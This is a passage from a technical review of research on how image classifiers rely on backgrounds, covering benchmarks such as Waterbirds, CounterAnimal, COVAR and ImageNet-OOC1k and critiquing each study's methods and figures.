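which gives $x = 73.8$ and a difference of 16.1 points between fitting and wrong backgrounds. A further set always takes the background from the next class on the list, and accuracy there was 71.2 per cent.

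A network with a small gap may still use the background, since the object's own score may be high enough to keep the label the same.

It is unclear why the usual ImageNet training gives a smaller gap. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations on a related dataset. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3, and adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it. The ImageNet-trained network may have scored low on backgrounds alone simply because 630 of its 1,000 possible answers lie outside the nine classes, giving it more ways to be wrong.

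The background-only pictures also leak some information about the object. A network trained only on objects against black, which could not have learned anything about scenery, still scored about 23 per cent on them, probably helped by the size of the covered box.

### Pictures that need their background, and backgrounds that fool

Xiao and colleagues also compared predictions picture by picture, using a ResNet-50 trained on the smaller basic version of ImageNet-9. The network classified about 35 per cent of test pictures correctly in their original form but incorrectly when the object had a random background. They conclude that the network needs the background to classify these pictures correctly.

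That conclusion is too strong for some of the pictures. The same network's accuracy fell from 86.0 to 73.8 per cent when the new background came from the right class, so pasting alone could account for roughly a third of the 35 per cent. The original background misled the network in only about 3 per cent of pictures, so backgrounds in ordinary photographs help far more often than they hurt.

A deliberately chosen background misleads the network much more often than a random one. For 87.5 per cent of objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. The most effective background from a photograph of an insect made the network answer "insect" for 52 per cent of the objects that were not insects.

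The 87.5 per cent figure is the worst case over a large search, in which the other eight classes supply up to 3,600 backgrounds for each object. Even if each background had only a one in a thousand chance of fooling the network, independently of the rest, at least one background would fool the network for 97 per cent of objects. The 52 per cent figure is more striking because it comes from a single background.

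More accurate networks tend to have smaller gaps. Among five networks with ordinary ImageNet training, the least accurate scored 67.9 per cent on ImageNet and had a gap of 13.6 points, while the most accurate scored 80.0 per cent and had a gap of 7.8 points. The trend is loose, since ResNet-50 had the smallest gap but was third in accuracy. The most accurate network also did better than the least accurate on backgrounds alone (20.6 against 15.7 per cent) and much better on objects with random backgrounds (77.6 against 56.1 per cent). Better networks thus seem to get more information from the background and still make fewer errors when the background does not match the object, because they recognise the object more reliably.

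### Noise on the object and noise around it

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, left the background in place and added random noise to either the object or the background. They used seven strengths of noise and compared classifiers' accuracy. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as ship, bird and truck, with an outline of every object.

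Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with noise on the foreground, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar{a}$ their mean. The relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})} .$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that mean, so the score lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. A network that scores 60 per cent with noise on the object and 80 per cent with noise on the background has an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. One that scores 85 and 95 per cent has an RFS of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The second network loses less accuracy overall, but a larger share of that loss comes from noise on the object.

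On average, noise on the object did more harm than noise on the background, but this varied greatly by class. For ships, background noise often did more harm, and heat maps of the pixels that most affected the score highlighted water and coasts. For birds, the heat maps highlighted twigs and branches.

Training also affected RFS. ResNets with adversarial training, which uses pictures with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors, had the lowest RFS. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues because earlier work had linked reliance on background to weakness against such changes. The result fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that a similar kind of training did not reduce the BG-gap. Networks trained by comparing pairs, such as CLIP, also tended to have a lower RFS than networks trained on labels. As the noise grew stronger, RFS rose in transformers but stayed mostly stable in ResNets.

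These comparisons are better evidence of how networks differ than of how much of the answer comes from the background. Features at the object's location also depend on nearby pixels, so noise on the background can damage the network's features for the object itself. But a second test, with a plain grey background, supports the ranking. The adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR, another network trained on pairs of pictures, lost the most accuracy, and transformers did well.

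The result for ships may not hold for a 1,000-class task. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer on the ten RIVAL10 classes. The nine classes other than ships are land vehicles, aircraft and animals, so open water almost identifies a ship. Open water is a much weaker clue among 1,000 classes that include sharks, seabirds and submarines.

### Animals at unfamiliar camera sites

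Camera traps are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, so they provide natural photographs in which the background at each site hardly changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained Inception-v3 on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on different days and at nine new sites. The table gives error rates for pictures that contain an animal.

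| Input | Familiar sites | New sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 points |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 points |

Cropping removes most of the background and roughly halves the difference between sites. This is consistent with the background causing part of the loss, but cropping also enlarges the animal and removes the need to locate it, so it would help even if the network never used the background. On cropped pictures, the error is still more than twice as high at new sites as at familiar ones.

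Much of the remaining difference probably comes from other things that vary by site. Some cameras use infrared light and others a white flash, and they face the animals from different distances and heights. Each site also has its own mix of species. A network could learn that the animal on a certain hillside is usually a coyote, which would help it only at that site. The overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new sites, so Beery and colleagues think a general shift in species is unlikely to explain the loss.

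Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute sharp drops in performance in new regions to both new backgrounds and species that the network has never seen. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of wildlife pictures from Japanese farmland and woods, still calls the drop at unseen sites a central challenge. It also notes that no earlier framework could evaluate region, camera placement, image type and lighting together on a single dataset. ObjectNet has a related limitation because its photographs combine unusual backgrounds with unusual orientations.

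Camera-trap results are therefore good evidence of how a classifier will perform at a new site, but weak evidence of how much that performance depends on the background.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

Waterbirds also uses pasted pictures, but it tests a single, known association between the type of bird and the background. Sagawa and colleagues built it while developing group-based training, by placing cut-out birds on photographs of water or land. A classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and the main score is accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

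In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five vision-language models on Waterbirds without further training. ALIGN and AltCLIP, like CLIP, match pictures with phrases.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 41.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 80.4% | 27.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 88.6% | 27.6% |
| ALIGN | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| AltCLIP | 90.3% | 37.2% |

Guessing between two labels would score 50 per cent, so four of the five models did worse than guessing on their worst group. Something in those pictures, or in the wording of the labels, pushed them towards the wrong answer. The background is the obvious candidate, since a land scene may match the word "landbird" better than the bird in it matches "waterbird".

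Worst-group accuracy alone cannot show how much of a model's answer comes from the background. If a model answered "landbird" for 70 per cent of waterbirds on each background, its worst-group accuracy would be 30 per cent even though the background had no effect. Isolating the background's effect with this dataset requires comparing results for the same kind of bird on water and on land.

The effect of wording depends on the model. When Ye and colleagues chose a phrase for each picture from 80 templates, worst-group accuracy for the larger CLIP transformer rose from 27.6 to 47.8 per cent, with the same pictures and weights. It barely changed for CLIP's ResNet-50 and fell by 3 percentage points for ALIGN.

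### CounterAnimal and the causes of CLIP's errors

CounterAnimal, which Qizhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests for the same weakness in photographs of 45 kinds of animal. It has an easy set and a hard set, which is supposed to show animals against backgrounds unusual for them. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) point out in *Concept Regions Matter* that the division depends on CLIP's own accuracy, so CLIP's lower score on the hard set is partly built in. The two sets can also differ in pose, viewpoint and scale, as the flamingo photographs do.

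To find out where the errors come from, Agarwal and colleagues developed a way to estimate which regions support CLIP's label. The program sorts the picture's patches into clusters with similar features and blocks attention to one cluster at a time, in every layer. If $s$ is the similarity between the picture and the label, and $s_k$ the similarity with cluster $k$ blocked, the weight of that cluster is

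$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)} .$$

The program then compares the resulting map with outlines of the foreground and background. An error counts as background-driven if the evidence for the wrong label lies mainly in the background.

CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1 per cent of the pictures in the easy set and 46.6 per cent in the hard set. Background-driven errors made up 6.23 per cent of the errors in the easy set and 7.26 per cent in the hard set, or 2.0 and 3.4 per cent of all pictures in each set. They therefore account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5 percentage-point difference in error rate. In most of its errors, the model confused animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

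This is a strong objection to reading CounterAnimal's accuracy gap as a measure of background reliance, but the method probably undercounts the influence of context. It outlines every prominent object as foreground, so if CLIP labels a picture "bucket" because a bucket stands beside the animal, the error does not count as background-driven, even though the bucket is context for the animal.

The background can also change the label in a close decision without supplying most of the evidence. Suppose a jaguar's body adds 5.1 to the score for "jaguar" and 5.0 to the score for "cheetah", and the grass adds 0.3 to "cheetah". The grass changes the label to "cheetah", even though the animal's body supplies 5.0 of the 5.3 points for that label.

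### Railway tracks and train labels

Agarwal and colleagues then made their own test set, COVAR, in which they controlled the background. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach and a living room. CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on these 33,000 pictures than on the originals. Accuracy hardly fell for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

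The 23.78 points are not comparable with the BG-gap because COVAR has no control set in which the editor swaps one fitting background for another. The figure therefore includes any damage from the editing itself.

Other versions of the pictures changed the viewpoint, turned the whole image upside down, or shrank the object within a larger scene. The last column of the table shows the error rate multiplied by the background-driven share.

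| COVAR pictures | CLIP's accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| Also upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |
| Also from a new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Also with a smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

Shrinking the object had the clearest effect on how much classifiers relied on the background. An African elephant on a railway track was classified correctly at its original size but as a "freight car" when it was smaller. Changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy almost as much, but the share of errors driven by the background barely changed. The number of these errors still rose because there were more errors of every kind. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that viewpoint errors mostly reflect a general lack of robustness.

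The researchers also pooled CLIP's predictions for each setting. On railway tracks, the leading labels were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". The test set includes electric locomotives, so some of the "locomotive" labels may have been right. But it contains no bullet trains or freight cars, so those labels were all wrong. The other settings give weaker evidence. "Arabian camel" was the leading label in the desert and "chimpanzee" in the tropical forest, but both animals are in the test set and appear in every setting. The researchers list the leading labels without their frequencies, so we can't tell how often CLIP predicted a train on railway tracks.

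Larger models were more accurate on COVAR but did not rely less on the background. Among 18 variants of CLIP and the related SigLIP, the most accurate scored 65.2 per cent on the new backgrounds, and 15.9 per cent of its errors were background-driven, almost the same share as for ViT-B/16. Models with smaller patches usually had a lower share of background-driven errors, consistent with what Moayeri and colleagues found for transformers. OpenAI's two smallest CLIP transformers were an exception on the pictures where only the background changed.

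Unlike CLIP and similar models, models that answer questions in words, such as GPT-5, use a language model to produce the answer. The language model could reduce the influence of a railway track in the background, or it could increase it, because trains and tracks appear together in text as well as in photographs.

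## What happens inside a model when object and background disagree

Xiao and colleagues compared fitting backgrounds with random ones. They measured how much a mismatch hurts classification, but not how the effect grows with the size of the mismatch. Bersch and colleagues built ImageNet-OOC1k, a set of composite images in which the degree of mismatch varies. They also examined a vision transformer's patches on the same kind of image and found that in about a third of its errors, many patches supported the right class.

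### A distance between classes

The set has 1,137 inpainted backgrounds, of which 558 are natural scenes such as fields and rivers, 533 are human settings such as roads and rooms, and 46 fit neither group. The 12,321 cut-out objects come from 918 ImageNet classes. The main experiment used 260 backgrounds and 953,862 composites.

Bersch and colleagues measure how far an object is from a background by comparing the object's class with the class of the object that originally stood there. A scene that once held a hen is therefore close to other birds. The distance does not depend on what the scene itself shows, so a lawn that held a hen and a lawn that held a lawnmower have different distances to the same object.

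The distance between two classes comes from their weight vectors, or prototypes. For classifier $m$, with weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$, it is

$$D_{ij}^{(m)} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|} .$$

Typical distances vary between classifiers. The researchers therefore subtract each classifier's mean distance $\mu_m$, divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and average over ten classifiers, five of them vision transformers and five CNNs:

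$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{D_{ij}^{(m)} - \mu_m}{\sigma_m} .$$

Suppose one classifier puts two classes 0.90 apart, and its distances between classes have a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The pair is two standard deviations below the mean, so this classifier contributes −2. A second classifier puts the same pair 0.70 apart, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so it contributes −1. The average is −1.5, which means the two classes are closer than usual. A last step rescales all distances between different classes to run from 0 to 1.

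### How accuracy falls with distance

For each background, the researchers ranked the classes from nearest to furthest. All 35 models tested, which included CNNs, transformers and CLIP, had lower top-1 accuracy on the 25 furthest ranks than on the 25 nearest. The drop ranged from about 9 to 19 percentage points and averaged 14.5. A straight line fitted to all the ranks drops by only about 9 points for a typical model, so accuracy must fall faster near the ends of the ranking than in the middle.

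On the empty backgrounds, the models named the missing object 13.3 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class, compared with 2.9 per cent in a control with shuffled labels. A background therefore seems to favour a whole family of classes, such as birds, which may explain why related objects are less affected by a mismatched background. Some of the wrong answers were reasonable, since "seashore" and "valley" are ImageNet classes and a picture of an empty coast does show a seashore.

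Accuracy tended to rise with distance for 76 of the 260 backgrounds, and the trend was strong for 25 of them. These backgrounds were more often human settings, while those where accuracy fell with distance were more often natural scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations about which objects belong in them.

The same pattern could arise because some objects are easier to recognise than others. Every background appeared with the same 918 classes, but their order by distance differed between backgrounds. If animals were easier to recognise in composites than manufactured objects, accuracy would fall with distance on backgrounds that had held animals and rise on those that had held tools or vehicles, even if the scenery had no effect. The trends for individual backgrounds do not control for this.

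### Pasting errors and circular distances

Object difficulty explains part of the overall decline. After adjustment for placement, size and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out, the drop was 9.9 points, about two-thirds of the original 14.5.

Flaws in the pasting explain much less. None of 18 measured properties, including size and outline, varied much with distance. Controlling for visible edges in a separate sample of 30,000 composites changed the slope only from 0.585 to 0.583 points per 100 ranks. However, these controls cannot separate a mismatch in meaning from a mismatch in appearance for a particular object and background. A fish cut from blue water may blend better into another underwater scene than into a kitchen.

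The result could also be circular, because the distance comes from the weights of ten classifiers, eight of which were among the 35 models tested. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points for these eight and by 13.3 points for models from unrelated families, so the overlap cannot explain the decline. To test the distance itself, Bersch and colleagues replaced it with several alternatives. For three of them, they trained linear classifiers on features from DINO, DINOv2 and MAE, which had learned without labels, and computed distances from the new weights.

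| Source of the distance | Change in accuracy, nearest to furthest |
|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classifiers | −14.5 points |
| Linear classifier on DINO | −8.1 points |
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 | −10.2 points |
| Linear classifier on MAE | −12.5 points |
| Best match between photographs, DINOv2 features | +2.2 points |

Accuracy first fell and then rose as distance increased when DINOv2 was used to measure the visual similarity between photographs of the two classes. Counting the steps between the class names in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, gave a similar U-shaped curve. The steady decline therefore depends on measuring distance by how a classifier separates the ImageNet classes, which makes "semantic distance" a rather broad name for that measure.

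Classifiers learn each class's weights from whole photographs, so two classes may have similar weights because the objects look alike or because they appear in similar settings. If the second reason matters, the distance between two classes' weights partly measures how different their usual backgrounds are, which would make a decline with distance less surprising.

### Decoding the patches

The internal analysis used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that computes its answer from the CLS token alone, after 12 layers of processing called blocks. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the same class weights to the patches. If $x_i$ is a patch's vector and the rows of $E$ are the class prototypes, then

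$$p_i = E x_i$$

gives the patch's score for every class, and the highest score gives its decoded class. Decoding requires no extra training.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, 67 per cent of ViT-B/16's patches decoded to the right class after the last block. At least one patch did so in 97.45 per cent of photographs, although the network's accuracy was only 85.69 per cent. The 97.45 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a photograph counts if just one of its 196 patches decodes correctly.

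A patch can decode to "bicycle" without showing any of the bicycle. In a related network, ViT-B/32, 56 per cent of background patches decoded to the object's class. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches, the share of all patches that decoded correctly fell from 60.7 to 0.1 per cent, so correct decoding depends on information from other patches. When they instead removed the object's patches from the input, 38.7 per cent of the background patches still decoded to the object's class. Background patches therefore seem to get the class partly from the object and partly from the background itself.

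### Four outcomes

Bersch and colleagues decoded the patches of 75,000 composites. For a patch with decoded class $\hat{c}_p$, they calculated whether that class was nearer to the object's class or to the class originally linked to the background:

$$s_p = D(\hat{c}_p, c_{\text{background}}) - D(\hat{c}_p, c_{\text{object}}) .$$

A positive value favours the object. Patches with values between −0.0945 and 0.0945 count as undecided. The balance is the share of decided patches that favour the object. The balance and the number of patches that decode to exactly the right class together determine the outcome.

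| Outcome | Final answer | Patches with exactly the right class | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean win | Right | At least 20 | Above 0.75 |
| Contested win | Right | All other right answers | All other right answers |
| Found-but-lost | Wrong | At least 20 | Any |
| No detection | Wrong | Fewer than 20 | Any |

Suppose an image shows a bicycle in a scene that originally contained a shark. Fifty patches decode to "bicycle", 40 to other vehicles and 60 to kinds of fish, while 46 are undecided. Excluding the undecided patches, the balance is 90/150, or 0.6. The case is a contested win if the final answer is "bicycle" and found-but-lost if it is "tiger shark".

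ViT-B/16 classified 57.2 per cent of the composites correctly. Another 14.1 per cent were found-but-lost, and the remaining 28.7 per cent had no detection. Accuracy fell as distance increased. No-detection cases accounted for most of the drop, while the number of found-but-lost cases changed only modestly. Most of the decline therefore occurs because fewer patches come to represent the object's class.

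The average cut-out covered about a tenth of the picture, an area of 20 patches. In clean wins, an average of 142 patches decoded to the object's class by the end, so the class had spread far into the background. The average was about 54 in found-but-lost cases and 3.5 in no-detection cases, where even most of the object's own patches did not decode to its class.

### When the patches and the CLS token diverge

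The correct class was among the CLS token's top five classes in 98.7 per cent of found-but-lost cases, usually in second place, but in only 37 per cent of no-detection cases.

Bersch and colleagues also followed the found-but-lost cases from block to block. Up to the second-to-last block, the patches and the CLS token both moved towards the object's class. In the last block the patches kept doing so, but the CLS token's closeness to the object's class (one minus the distance from its decoded class) fell from about 48 to 23 per cent. The researchers interpret this as a possible failure of aggregation, meaning that the network has evidence for the object but does not combine it into the right answer.

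Part of this contrast comes from the definition of found-but-lost, which selects pictures where the CLS token ends up wrong and at least 20 patches end up right. Even if the last block changed both at random, this selection would favour cases where the CLS token had moved away from the object and the patches had moved towards it. Choosing cases by their state in the second-to-last block and then following them would avoid this bias.

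The patches' final states also cannot affect the answer, because the CLS token in the last block reads the patches as they were at the end of the previous block, and no information passes between the patches and the CLS token afterwards. As Vilas and colleagues point out, the final processing step on the patches can affect the answer only in a network that averages them. The CLS token therefore had no chance to use the stronger patch evidence in ViT-B/16's last block. The relevant evidence is in the patches one block earlier, which the CLS token could read.

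ViT-RelPos-B/16 had a similar share of found-but-lost cases, 14.9 per cent. This transformer averages all its patches to reach an answer, so in these cases the other patches outweigh those that favour the object.

### Recovering answers from the patches

If the object's class is still present in the second-to-last block, it might be possible to recover the right answer from there. In found-but-lost cases, patches that support the right class tend to be close together, while those that support the wrong answer are more scattered. For a class $c$, let $P_c$ be the set of patches that decode to it in that block, $r_p$ the row and column of patch $p$, and $\bar{r}_c$ their average position. The spread is

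$$\mathrm{spread}(c) = \frac{1}{|P_c|} \sum_{p \in P_c} \| r_p - \bar{r}_c \| .$$

The re-ranking rule replaces the network's answer with its second choice if three conditions hold:

- The answer's spread is larger than the second choice's by more than 1, measured in patch widths.
- The CLS token's scores for the two classes differ by less than 1.
- The distance between the two classes is more than 0.5, which prevents swaps between similar classes such as two breeds of dog.

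Suppose the model's first choice is "tiger shark", supported by four patches at the corners of a 7 × 7 square, and its second choice is "bicycle", supported by four patches in a 2 × 2 block. The patches have a spread of 4.2 for "tiger shark" and 0.7 for "bicycle". If "tiger shark" scores 8.2, "bicycle" scores 7.6, and the classes are 0.8 apart, the rule changes the answer to "bicycle".

The rule recovered 4,277 of the found-but-lost cases, about 41 per cent, and corrected 428 other errors. It also made 456 correct answers wrong. The net gain was 4,249 correct answers out of 75,000, or 5.7 percentage points. Without the condition on class distance, the rule made 953 correct answers wrong and the net gain was 5.5 points.

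These results are in-sample, because Bersch and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same composites. When they applied the rule unchanged to four other transformers, accuracy rose by only 0.9 to 1.9 points. For the smallest transformer, ViT-S/16, the rule made more correct answers wrong than it recovered found-but-lost cases, and the net gain came from correcting other errors. One or two points is therefore a better estimate of the gain on a new network.

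It is also unclear how much the spread contributes. All six published versions of the rule use it, so there is no comparison with a rule based only on the scores and the class distance. A class that no patch supports gets the largest possible spread, 18.4, so the rule also tends to reject it.

This kind of rule is well suited to composites because most of them pair an object with a background from a distant class. In ordinary photographs the background usually supports the right answer, so the same swaps might do more harm. The researchers describe the rule as a diagnostic test and do not propose it for practical use.

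### Interventions on patches and attention

Re-ranking changes the answer after the network has finished, so it cannot show what caused the error. Attention maps are also weak evidence of the cause. *FVG-PT* (2026) presents examples in which CLIP's attention shifts away from the object when its answer is wrong. But *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, tested the effect of removing an attention head, one of several units in a layer that direct attention in parallel. In 62 per cent of the images, the head gave 34.6 per cent of its attention to written annotations. Removing the head affected these images no more than the others. The other heads may have carried the same information, so the test does not prove that the annotations were irrelevant.

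Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch in ViT-B/16 by how similar its vector was to the CLS token's. The highest-scoring patches were mostly in the background. Covering more than half the picture, highest-scoring patches first, did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet photographs, but covering the lowest-scoring patches first reduced it sharply. The background patches' vectors therefore contain class information, but the network does not need those patches' pixels to classify the object.

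Shi and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer in which patches could exchange information only within small windows. The patch most similar to the CLS token lay within the object's box in 59.8 per cent of photographs, compared with 50.1 per cent for the usual design, but accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. This supports the idea that long-range attention spreads information about the object into the background. Shi and colleagues treat this spread as a flaw because it makes objects harder to locate. In ImageNet-OOC1k, however, the spread is greatest when the network classifies the image correctly.

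In CLIP, some patches draw attention away from others without contributing useful detail. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) replaced these patches with ordinary neighbours in the last layers. Given a caption, the model then ranked the right photograph first 37.47 per cent of the time on one test, up from 35.33 per cent. Changing the information available to the CLS token may improve CLIP's results without retraining, though this test did not involve mismatched backgrounds.

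None of these interventions used ImageNet-OOC1k. A direct test would run the network on the same bicycle against a fitting background and an unrelated one, then copy the background patches' vectors from the first run into the second, just before the last block. If this corrected a wrong prediction to "bicycle", those vectors would have caused the error.

The best causal evidence on mismatched backgrounds comes from the Waterbirds dataset. CLIP's image vector is a sum of contributions, many of them from individual attention heads. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, used this to identify heads that pushed the model towards the wrong bird, by comparing mismatched pictures it got wrong with those it got right. They replaced the output of these heads with its average over the dataset. In other heads, which carried information about the birds, they strengthened the features that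 distinguish waterbirds from landbirds.

| Model | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 73.3% | 72.1% | 74.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 84.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 50.3% | 71.3% | 69.5% | 74.9% |

The same changes to randomly chosen heads worked poorly, so the choice of heads mattered. Replacing the misleading heads helped by itself, but strengthening the bird features helped considerably more. Much of the improvement therefore came from better evidence about the bird, and less from removing the background's influence.

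Replacing a different set of heads reduced CLIP's ability to name the background much more than replacing the misleading heads did. CLIP may therefore represent the background in some heads and its association with a type of bird in others.

On the hard set of CounterAnimal, the method raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Yeo and colleagues reused the misleading heads they had found on Waterbirds, which may matter less for other animals. The method may also have had little to correct, since Agarwal and colleagues found that most of CLIP's errors on that set come from confusing animals that look alike.

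## Rotation and background changed together

Most of the experiments described so far change either the pose or the background and keep the other fixed. A bus lying on its roof in a snowy field is unusual in both ways, and the drops in accuracy from each change alone may not add up to the drop from both together.

### Why separate tests can mislead

In an invented example, a network shown an upright bicycle on a street scores "bicycle" 3 points higher than any other class. Rotating the bicycle lowers this lead by 2 points, and so does replacing the street with a kitchen.

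| | Street | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Upright bicycle | +3 | +1 |
| Turned bicycle | +1 | −1 |

Neither turning the bicycle nor moving it to the kitchen changes the label on its own, so testing each change separately would show no loss of accuracy. But the network mislabels the bicycle when both changes are made together. If turning the bicycle instead lowered the lead by 5 points, the network would already mislabel it on the street, and moving it to the kitchen could not add another error.

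Two changes interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Let $A_{00}$ be the accuracy with neither change, $A_{10}$ with rotation only, $A_{01}$ with a new background only, and $A_{11}$ with both. The interaction is

$$I = (A_{10} - A_{11}) - (A_{00} - A_{01}) ,$$

which is the extra accuracy that the new background costs when the object is rotated. With accuracies of 90, 70, 80 and 45 per cent, the background costs 10 points for upright objects and 25 for rotated ones, so $I$ is 15 points. Calculating it requires all four accuracies.

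### Turning the object, the background or both

Abbas and Deny measured all four combinations for in-plane rotation, using objects from their ObjectPose dataset and scenes that suited them. They also tested objects rotated out-of-plane with the scenes behind them replaced by plain grey. The strongest networks, including the Noisy Student EfficientNets and SWAG, responded differently from most of the weaker ones.

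| Object | Change to the background | Most weaker networks | Strongest networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Turned | Accuracy fell | Little or no effect |
| Turned in-plane | Turned with the object | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose |
| Turned out-of-plane | Replaced with grey | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose |

Abbas and Deny suggest that the weaker networks use the background as evidence and recognise it best when it is upright. They think the mismatch between an upright background and a rotated object makes the strongest networks less accurate.

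Mismatch seems to hurt the strongest networks when an upside-down bus is on an upright street, but not when an upright bus is on an upside-down street. Both images are mismatched by 180 degrees, so mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. These networks may score "bus" so far above other labels when the bus is upright that a mismatched street does not change the label.

Another possible explanation is how the networks were trained. The Noisy Student networks trained on rotated pictures, so a bus that turns with its street resembles their training data more than a bus that turns by itself. This does not explain the results for SWAG, which had no such training, unless its Instagram pictures included many tilted ones. It also does not explain why a grey background helped, though that may be because it removed distracting detail.

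The grey corners in some of the pictures could also have contributed. Abbas and Deny describe the circular crop only for pictures with a rotated background, not for pictures of a rotated object on an upright background. If the circle touches the edges of a square picture, the crop would replace about a fifth of the picture with grey. Grey backgrounds helped the strongest networks and hurt most of the others, so grey corners could have pushed the results in the reported directions. Using the same corners in every condition would rule this out. Training one network design both with and without rotated pictures would test the training explanation.

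### Multiplying the chances of success

Abbas and Deny also tested a simple model of how errors combine. It predicts the chance of success under two changes by multiplying the chances under each:

$$p_{\text{both}} = p_{\text{rotated}} \times p_{\text{shrunk}} .$$

If a network recognises 80 per cent of rotated objects and 70 per cent of shrunken ones, the model predicts that it will recognise 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.7) of objects that are both. Subtracting the two losses, 20 and 30 points, from 100 would give 50 per cent.

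Abbas and Deny randomly rotated each object about three axes and shrank it down to roughly the smallest size at which they could still recognise it. They used a grey background in every picture to avoid complex interference between object and scene. Accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points lower than on the usual upright views, and the best network, a Noisy Student EfficientNet, scored 75 per cent. The product was close to the measured accuracy for most networks.

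The model assumes that a network fails on a picture with both changes only if it would have failed with at least one of them alone. It also assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent, so a network that fails on an object when rotated is no more or less likely to fail on it when small. In the example, the network correctly classifies 80 of every 100 objects when they are rotated, and 70 per cent of those 80 when they are also shrunk, which leaves 56. If all 20 objects that it fails on when rotated were among the 30 it fails on when small, it would classify 70 correctly under both changes. If no object were in both groups, it would classify 50 correctly. Accuracy could fall below 50 per cent only if the network classified some objects correctly under each change alone but not under both together, like the bicycle in the kitchen.

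A good fit to the average does not prove independence. Suppose half the objects are easy, with accuracies of 100 per cent when rotated and 90 per cent when small, and the other half are hard, with accuracies of 60 and 50 per cent. The averages are again 80 and 70 per cent. If failures are independent within each half, accuracy under both changes is 90 per cent for the easy objects and 30 per cent for the hard ones, so overall accuracy is 60 per cent instead of 56.

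The product also counts ordinary errors twice. If the network misclassifies 10 per cent of objects even when they are upright and large, and still misclassifies them under each change, those errors lower both the 80 and the 70 per cent figures. Dividing the product by 0.9 corrects for this and gives 62 per cent.

If accuracies still multiply when more changes are combined, small losses add up quickly. A network with 90 per cent accuracy under each of five independent changes would have 59 per cent under all five together. Abbas and Deny suggest testing further combinations, such as shifts and the removal of texture.

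The model, which multiplies two probabilities, is unlikely to work for the strongest networks when both object and background turn. Turning the background along with the object helped these networks, but the model predicts that it would not, because turning the background hardly affected their accuracy on upright objects. A product of two probabilities can never be larger than either of them, so the model cannot represent two changes that partly cancel out.

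### ObjectNet and the dispute over cropping

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test set of photographs of real objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Crowd workers took the photographs with a mobile app. The set has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet, and its licence forbids training on it. Randomising the backgrounds keeps classifiers from succeeding by, for example, associating frying pans with cookers.

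The *ObjectNet* abstract reports a 40 to 45 per cent drop in performance compared with other benchmarks. This figure doesn't separate the effects of rotation, background and viewpoint, or measure their interactions. The photographs also differ from ImageNet's in other ways, including clutter.

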